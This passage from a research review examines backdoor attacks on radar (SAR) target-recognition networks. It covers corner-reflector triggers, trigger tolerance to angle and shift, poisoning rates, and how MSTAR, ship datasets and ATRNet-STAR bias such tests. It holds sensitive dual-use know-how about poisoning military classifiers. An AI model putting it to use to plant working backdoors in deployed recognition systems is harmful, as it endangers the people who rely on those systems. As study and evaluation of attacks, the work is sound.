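A sphere reflects equally in all directions, so its orientation would not matter, but its echo is weak. By Doerry's formula, a metal sphere with a radius of 30 centimetres has a radar cross-section of 0.28 square metres, less than 1% of that of the trihedral with 30-centimetre edges.

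### A point echo compared with a square patch

Radar engineers test an image's sharpness by looking at the radar's point response, which is how a single tiny reflector appears in the image. Doerry and Bickel call the perfect point target "mythical" because nothing infinitely small could return a useful echo, but a corner reflector comes close. Czikhardt and colleagues describe the response as "sinc-like", with a central peak and weaker ripples along both axes.

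In *SAR Window Functions*, Dickey, Romero and Doerry attribute these ripples, or sidelobes, to the limited band of frequencies that a radar records. With the weighting that Peng and colleagues use for MSTAR, a reflector would have to be around 3,000 times as strong as the clutter for its sidelobes to be as bright as the clutter.

Peng and colleagues' imaging settings also determine the shape of the central peak. If it falls exactly on a pixel, the amplitudes compare with those of a uniform 3 by 3 patch as follows:

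| Pixel | Point response | Uniform patch |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 100% | 100% |
| One pixel up, down, left or right | 64% | 100% |
| One pixel away diagonally | 41% | 100% |
| Two pixels up, down, left or right | 11% | 0% |

At the same peak amplitude, the patch contains about 2.6 times as much energy. The point response also changes when the reflector moves by less than a pixel. If the peak falls halfway between two pixels, each pixel has about 90% of the full amplitude, and the spot looks wider and flatter.

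At this pixel size, the patch represents an area of about 50 by 60 centimetres that reflects uniformly. A rough surface would show speckle, and a smooth plate would look bright at a few angles and dark at most others, so neither would reliably give all nine pixels the same value.

This mismatch may matter less than the changes with angle. Many networks combine neighbouring pixels in their early layers, so a network that detects a square patch might also respond to a round spot of similar brightness. Hou and colleagues' patch is the obvious one to test, but they did not compare it with a point response.

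### Training a trigger to tolerate change

The network may not need an identical trigger each time. If the poisoned chips show the trigger at many angles and against many samples of clutter, the network may learn to recognize it under all those conditions.

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) used a black and grey 3 by 3 square as the trigger in small colour photographs. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. It also fell sharply when they made the grey pixels darker, but making them brighter had little effect. If a radar classifier reacted in the same way, an unusually faint echo from the trigger would make the attack fail more often than an unusually strong one.

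Li and colleagues then randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training. The table gives attack success rates on VGG-19, one of their two networks, including those for the clean-label attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. For the last column, they shrank each test image by four pixels and padded it at random.

| Attack | Ordinary test image | Flipped | Shrunk and padded |
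|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| *BadNets*, random changes in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean-label | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| Clean-label, random changes in training | 86.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

Flipping did not hurt the ordinary clean-label attack because its trigger is symmetrical. Random changes made that attack much more tolerant but reduced its success on unaltered images. Li and colleagues suggest that the attack had too few poisoned images for a trigger that varies. SAR attackers would have the same problem because their datasets are small.

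Li and colleagues printed some of the triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The standard *BadNets* attack failed, while the version trained with random changes produced the target label for every photograph. *BATT* (2022) also attributes the weakness of fixed triggers in the physical world mainly to changes in the camera's distance and angle, and instead uses a transformation of the image as the trigger. A similar trigger that relied on turning the vehicle would be awkward for SAR, because ordinary training chips already show vehicles at every heading.

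The radar version of this training would recompute the reflector's echo for each chip's viewing direction and add it to the clutter as a complex number. Each chip would then supply its own sample of speckle with no extra work. *SATEN* gives some reason to expect that a network could learn from such data, because one network, after special training, identified the vehicle type with more than 99.5% accuracy in a mixture of real and virtual images.

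Angle coverage also mattered in the evasion attack *SAIPAS*. Its average fooling rate was 69.1% when the search used images taken 10° apart, but 37.0% when they were 90° apart.

Turning a vehicle can remove a reflector's echo almost completely, whereas flipping or shifting a photograph leaves the trigger in the picture. Suppose an attacker adds one level trihedral reflector to each of 137 MSTAR chips (a 5% poisoning rate), with the vehicle headings spread evenly over all directions. Only about 15 of those chips would show the trigger at half or more of the power it returns when facing the radar. Many of the others would carry the wrong label and almost no trigger, so the network would learn mistakes from them instead of the backdoor.

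The attacker could poison only chips taken at headings where the reflector is bright. But if the backdoor then worked on every chip within those 40° and on none outside them, its success rate over the full circle would be 11%. Training cannot make the trigger work at headings where the hull blocks the reflector's echo. More reflectors would cover more headings, but they would also make the vehicle more conspicuous and give the model a more complicated pattern to learn.

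A network that tolerates a wide range of trigger positions and brightnesses is also more likely to misidentify one of the vehicle's own bright spots as the trigger, which is a drawback for the attacker. Li and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the attacks they trained with random changes, so their experiment does not measure this effect even for photographs.

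## What MSTAR and the ship datasets can and cannot test

Zeng et al. and Hou et al. ran their SAR backdoor experiments on MSTAR, where viewing angles and surroundings are almost constant. Changes in these conditions would make a real trigger vary. Sandia National Laboratories collected the images from an aircraft in the 1990s, and two US military research bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory, released them.

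The MSTAR radar operated at 9.6 GHz, in X band, and sent and received only horizontally polarised waves. The ten classes are two tanks (T62 and T72), an infantry fighting vehicle (BMP2), two armoured personnel carriers (BTR60 and BTR70), a scout car (BRDM2), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL131) and a bulldozer (D7).

### The standard test and the harder ones

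In the usual MSTAR test, which researchers call the "standard operating condition", networks train on chips taken at 17° and classify chips taken at 15°. In the smaller version of the dataset, the T72 in the test chips is the same tank as in the training chips, seen from an angle 2° shallower. Networks now score about 99%.

Under "extended operating conditions", the test images differ more from the training images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the most common versions. One tests at depression angles of 15°, 30° and 45°, but includes only the 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU-23-4. Another trains on one BMP2 and one T72 and tests on other individual vehicles of those types. Experimenters have also turned the turret, hidden part of the vehicle, added noise or reduced the resolution. *ATRNet-STAR* counts more than 50 set-ups, so two "extended" results are often not comparable.

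The test at 30° and 45° would be the most useful for backdoor research, because a steeper view changes a reflector's brightness and its position in the image. But it has only three classes, so a network that guessed at random would give the target label a third of the time, compared with a tenth in the ten-class test. A success rate from the three-class test would mean little unless it was reported with the rate at which an unpoisoned network gives the target label.

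Some researchers make the standard test easier by splitting the data at random. *SRAW-Attack* mixed the MSTAR chips and split them at random 3:1 into training and test sets. Shaya avoids random splits because chips of the same vehicle at neighbouring headings are near-duplicates, and a random split puts them in both sets. In a backdoor experiment, a triggered test chip could then be almost a copy of a poisoned training chip.

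In their version of the standard split, Hou and colleagues list 299 training and 274 test chips for the T72. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual 232 and 196. A second T72 can't explain the extra 67 training chips, because each vehicle in the usual split contributes more than 230. Hou and colleagues give the same two numbers for the T62, the ZIL131 and the ZSU-23-4, so the T72 figures are most likely a copying error. The error would hardly affect their results, because if T72 is the target label, both versions leave 2,229 test chips from other classes.

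### Recognising a vehicle from the ground around it

A network can classify most MSTAR chips even when the vehicle is hidden. The usual explanation is that different vehicles stood on different patches of ground, and each vehicle's training and test chips show the same patch. All the patches were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass affect its radar echo. Shaya notes that the collection details that might confirm or refute this explanation are not public.

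Shaya traces the discovery to Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005), who showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the shared ground. They warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions. Zhou and colleagues (2018) later trained a network on clutter alone and reported more than 40% accuracy.

Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on photographs. In one version, Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. In another, Shaya kept only the central 64 by 64 pixels. Shaya applied the same masks in training and testing, and did similar experiments on ATRNet-STAR with a square of 80 by 80 pixels.

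| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Surroundings only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Random guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% |

The frame may contain parts of vehicle shadows as well as grass. At the pixel size Peng and colleagues calculate, the black square extends about 8 metres in range from the centre of the chip. At 17°, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 8 metres long, starting from its far side, so the tip of the shadow could reach into the frame at some headings. Shadows are informative, since Heiligers and Huizing (2018), whom Shaya cites, obtained 77.0% from the shadow alone. But a small network that Shaya trained from scratch still scored 39.9% when the frame was only 8 pixels wide, so shadow tips probably explain only part of the result.

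The table shows how much information the surroundings contain, but an ordinary network trained on whole chips could still ignore them. Belloni and colleagues (2021) tested how much a trained classifier relies on the surroundings by altering its input chips. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter, and to 27% when they hid the vehicle. Some of that drop occurred because the network had never seen such images, since Shaya's network, which was trained on the vehicle square, reached 98.5%. Geng and colleagues made a more natural change, replacing the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

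### Measuring the share that comes from clutter

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much an ordinary network uses the ground. They divided each chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and computed the network's score for the correct class with every combination of the three. They replaced the missing regions with faint noise. The Shapley value then averages how much clutter adds to each combination of the other regions:

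*clutter's value = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]*

Here *v* is the score when the network sees only the regions in brackets: *C* for clutter, *V* for vehicle and *S* for shadow. Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 4 with only clutter, 6 with only the vehicle and 2 with only the shadow. The score is 9 with clutter and vehicle, 5 with clutter and shadow, 7 with vehicle and shadow, and 12 with everything. Clutter's value is then 4, a third of the total score of 12.

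Across eight networks, clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% and exceeded the vehicle's share in four. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, but also relied most on clutter, so a user choosing by MSTAR accuracy would have picked the network that relied least on the vehicle.

Li and colleagues also identified part of the cause. They found that the ratio of the vehicle's average brightness to the clutter's differed between classes but was similar in each class's training and test chips, so a network can use it as a clue to the label. When they rescaled the clutter so that every chip had a ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, the networks relied less on clutter. Networks with many parameters still used it, apparently because they had learned the texture of the ground as well as its brightness.

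Evasion studies also support this, but less directly. *SRAW-Attack* states that networks rely too much on the background, citing earlier work and showing a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a decision. But heatmaps vary with the method used to produce them. When Cui and colleagues applied one method to the VGG16 network, it highlighted the corners of the chip, while their own method highlighted the vehicle. The attack in *SRAW-Attack* fooled eight networks on 78.6% of chips on average, but it warps both the vehicle and its surroundings, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the background.

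In *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification*, Kim, Han and colleagues altered the background, shadow and vehicle separately. They computed small pixel changes that fooled one network and tried them on seven others. Changes to the background fooled the other networks in 33.3% of cases, compared with 8.6% for the shadow and 4.9% for the vehicle. Kim and colleagues think the changes to the vehicle were too closely fitted to the first network. Region size may also matter, because the background covers most of the chip and gives the attack many more pixels to change.

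### What the shortcut could do to a backdoor

A network that can learn faint differences in the background grass should easily learn a bright spot that always appears with the same label. It might therefore learn a trigger from fewer poisoned chips than a network that used only the vehicle, especially if the trigger lies beside the vehicle. No SAR backdoor study appears to have tested this. An experimenter could plant the same trigger in two copies of MSTAR, one with the clutter shuffled between classes, and compare how many poisoned chips the attack needs in each.

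The shortcut could also hinder the attacker. In a dirty-label attack, a BMP2 chip labelled T72 still shows the ground around the BMP2, so the trigger has to outweigh both the vehicle and its background. In a clean-label attack, the T72's background already helps the network predict the label, so learning the trigger improves its predictions even less. The shuffled dataset would remove these obstacles along with the network's reliance on the background, so the attack could be easier or harder there than on the original data.

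The closest evidence comes from an experiment without poisoning. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken at depression angles of 15° and 60°, but left out ten of the 40 classes at 60°, then tested at 60°. A network trained only on 15° images recognised 22.4% of the test chips. When the training data also included the other 30 classes at 60°, accuracy on the missing ten fell to 9.0%. The network assigned 89.5% of their chips to one of those 30 classes, although random guessing would put only 75% of its errors there.

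According to Shaya, the network had learned to treat the look of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle belonged to one of the classes it had seen at 60°. This resembles a backdoor in that a feature unrelated to the vehicle pushes the answer towards certain labels. The effect is much weaker, because it favours a group of 30 classes instead of one. It also depends on how unfamiliar the vehicle looks. When the two training angles were 15° apart, accuracy on the missing classes fell only from 71.0% to 68.6%.

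Background differences would also complicate a physical experiment, as the change of room did for Bi and colleagues. If researchers imaged vehicles with a reflector on one day and without it on another, the grass might be wetter in one set of images, and the network could learn to detect the wet grass instead of the reflector.

### A fixed trigger in an easy test

MSTAR's standard split probably overstates how well a trigger works when it uses the same pixels in every chip. The vehicle is always in the centre and the ground around it is the same in training and testing, so the test would not reveal that a backdoor fails after a small shift or on different ground. This too is an inference from the dataset's design, not a measured result.

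The small number of chips makes poisoning rates hard to compare. The table gives the number of altered chips, assuming they replace originals. The two OpenSARShip rows cover the versions that Hou et al. and Cui et al. used.

| Training set | Chips | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, one vehicle per class | 2,747 | 27 | 137 |
| OpenSARShip, six classes | 1,200 | 12 | 60 |
| OpenSARShip, three classes | 480 | 5 | 24 |
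| ATRNet-STAR, standard split | 68,091 | 681 | 3,405 |

At a 1% poisoning rate on MSTAR, a dirty-label attacker who spread the poison evenly would alter three chips from each of the nine non-target classes, where each vehicle is imaged at more than 230 headings. The result could depend a good deal on which three chips are altered. An experimenter can measure this by repeating the attack with different random selections, which takes little compute on a dataset of this size. MSTAR is too small to test over a wide range whether the attack's effect depends on the number of poisoned chips or on their share of the training set.

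The 2,229 chips in the test set show only nine vehicles at closely spaced headings, so many of them are almost repeats. A success rate of 95% is therefore less certain than it would be on 2,229 independent chips, where the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

### Images of ships

Both ship datasets come from satellites that use C band, with wavelengths of about five to six centimetres. OpenSARShip contains images from Sentinel-1, a European satellite mission, and FUSAR-Ship contains images from Gaofen-3, a Chinese satellite. *ATRNet-STAR* gives these figures:

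| | OpenSARShip | FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 26,679 | 5,243 |
| Classes | 16 | 15 main classes, 98 subclasses |
| Resolution | 2.7 to 22 m | 1.1 to 1.7 m |
| Image width | 9 to 445 pixels | 512 pixels |

Large ships such as tankers cannot be placed on a test range and imaged from every side, so researchers can label them by matching their images to records from global ship-tracking systems. *ATRNet-STAR* reports that wrong labels remain a significant problem. Such errors could help to hide a dirty-label attack.

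Both ship datasets have a few common classes and many rare ones. FUSAR-Ship averages 53 images per subclass. Neither dataset has a standard split, so researchers choose their own classes. Cui and colleagues used three classes from OpenSARShip, with 160 training and 40 test images each. Hou and colleagues used six, with 200 training images each, but their test set is much less balanced, with 811 container ships and 121 fishing boats. Two of their classes are "cargo ship" and "general cargo", which sound hard to tell apart even with correct labels.

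An uneven test set can distort an attack success rate. If the target label is "fishing", container ships make up 34% of the test images from other classes, so the rate depends heavily on how the trigger affects container ships. Hou and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over several pairs of true and target classes, but reporting the success rate for each true class would remove it.

A backdoor that works on ship images is weak evidence that one would work on vehicles. The OpenSARShip images that Cui and colleagues selected have a resolution of about 3 metres in one direction and 22 in the other. Each resolution cell therefore covers at least about 60 square metres, over 600 times the area of an MSTAR cell. A trigger three cells wide in each direction would cover at least 8 by 66 metres, longer than most fishing boats, while on MSTAR it would span less than a metre. An attacker who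 edits files can add the same pattern to both datasets, but the two patterns would correspond to objects of very different sizes.

Ship images also vary in different ways from vehicle images. Satellites view ships from a limited range of angles, and the background is open sea or a harbour. *ATRNet-STAR* pretrained networks on its vehicle images and then gave them five training images per class from other datasets. The pretraining helped greatly with vehicles and aircraft but had little effect on ships. Features useful for one kind of target therefore seem to be of limited use for the other. Shaya mentions unpublished work on Sentinel-1 images in which location and ship size explain much of what networks learn, so ship datasets may have shortcuts of their own.

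A backdoor that works on both MSTAR and a ship dataset shows that networks can learn the trigger pattern against more than one kind of radar background. This result cannot show that a reflector on a tank would work, because the ship images contain no vehicles and their trigger is as artificial as the one in MSTAR.

### Pairing simulated and measured vehicles

SAMPLE, from 2019, pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles. It has 2,690 images in total. *ATRNet-STAR* notes that simulated images differ from measured ones in clutter, speckle and vehicle echoes.

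The pairs of simulated and measured images could test an attack by a supplier of synthetic training data. The experimenter would poison simulated images, train a model on them and then test it on measured images with the same trigger. If the attack failed, that would suggest that the backdoor depended on details of the simulation. Success would be less conclusive, because no vehicle in the set carries a physical trigger, so the trigger in the measured images would still be computed.

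### More scenes and angles in ATRNet-STAR

ATRNet-STAR covers a much wider range of conditions than MSTAR. *SAR-GTR* (2025) uses it because MSTAR has become too small and too idealised to test current methods. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandy area and bare soil. The images cover depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, four polarisation combinations, and the X and Ku frequency bands. Their resolution is 12 to 15 centimetres, about twice as fine as MSTAR's. The advertised total of 194,324 includes each image in two coordinate systems, and Shaya puts the number of separate chips at 97,375.

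The dataset's creators tested ten networks. The table gives the best accuracy in each test, where random guessing would score 2.5%.

| Test | Best network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all conditions | SARATR-X | 96.4% |
| Train in X band, test in Ku band | SARATR-X | 89.2% |
| Train on one polarisation, test on the others | SARATR-X | 84.6% |
| Train at 15° depression, test at 30° to 60° | ConvNeXt | 43.1% |
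| Train on simple scenes, test on complex ones | HDANet | 33.6% |
| Train on headings from 0° to 60°, test on the rest | ViT | 29.0% |

The 96.4% comes from a random split of the chips. The radar recorded the same view in several polarisations, so a vehicle's image in one polarisation may be in the training set while its image in another is in the test set. Despite the dataset's size, a backdoor test on this split could be almost as easy as one on MSTAR.

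The background shortcut also exists in ATRNet-STAR, where Shaya measured 63.3% accuracy without the vehicle. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, relies on the surroundings even more, with 67.5% accuracy on ATRNet-STAR and 79.2% on MSTAR without the vehicle. When Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the simple scenes and tested it on the complex ones, its accuracy was 22.8% with whole chips and 30.8% with only the vehicle square, because the new surroundings reduced the network's accuracy.

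This change of scene would test a backdoor severely. An experimenter could poison chips from the sandy area, train on the simple scenes and add the trigger to chips from the city. If the backdoor still worked, it could not depend on the ground in the poisoned training chips. The dataset's creators also placed each vehicle off-centre by a random amount, so a trigger at a fixed place in the chip would no longer stay in the same position relative to the vehicle. But comparing the results with those of an unpoisoned network would matter even more than on MSTAR, because such a network already gets at least two-thirds of these chips wrong.

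The two bands would also test a simulated reflector. ATRNet-STAR's Ku-band radar operates at 14.6 GHz, compared with 9.6 GHz in X band, so the same trihedral should have about 2.3 times the radar cross-section in Ku band. The dataset includes complex-valued images, so an experimenter could add the trigger's echo with its phase.

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues used SAMPLE or ATRNet-STAR in their reported experiments. ATRNet-STAR may also make it possible to measure real reflectors, because corner reflectors stood at the collection site. The published chips are cropped around the vehicles, but the dataset's team kept about 25 terabytes of raw echoes and invites requests for them. If the recordings include those reflectors at all four depression angles, researchers could use them to measure how much a real reflector's echo changes between passes.
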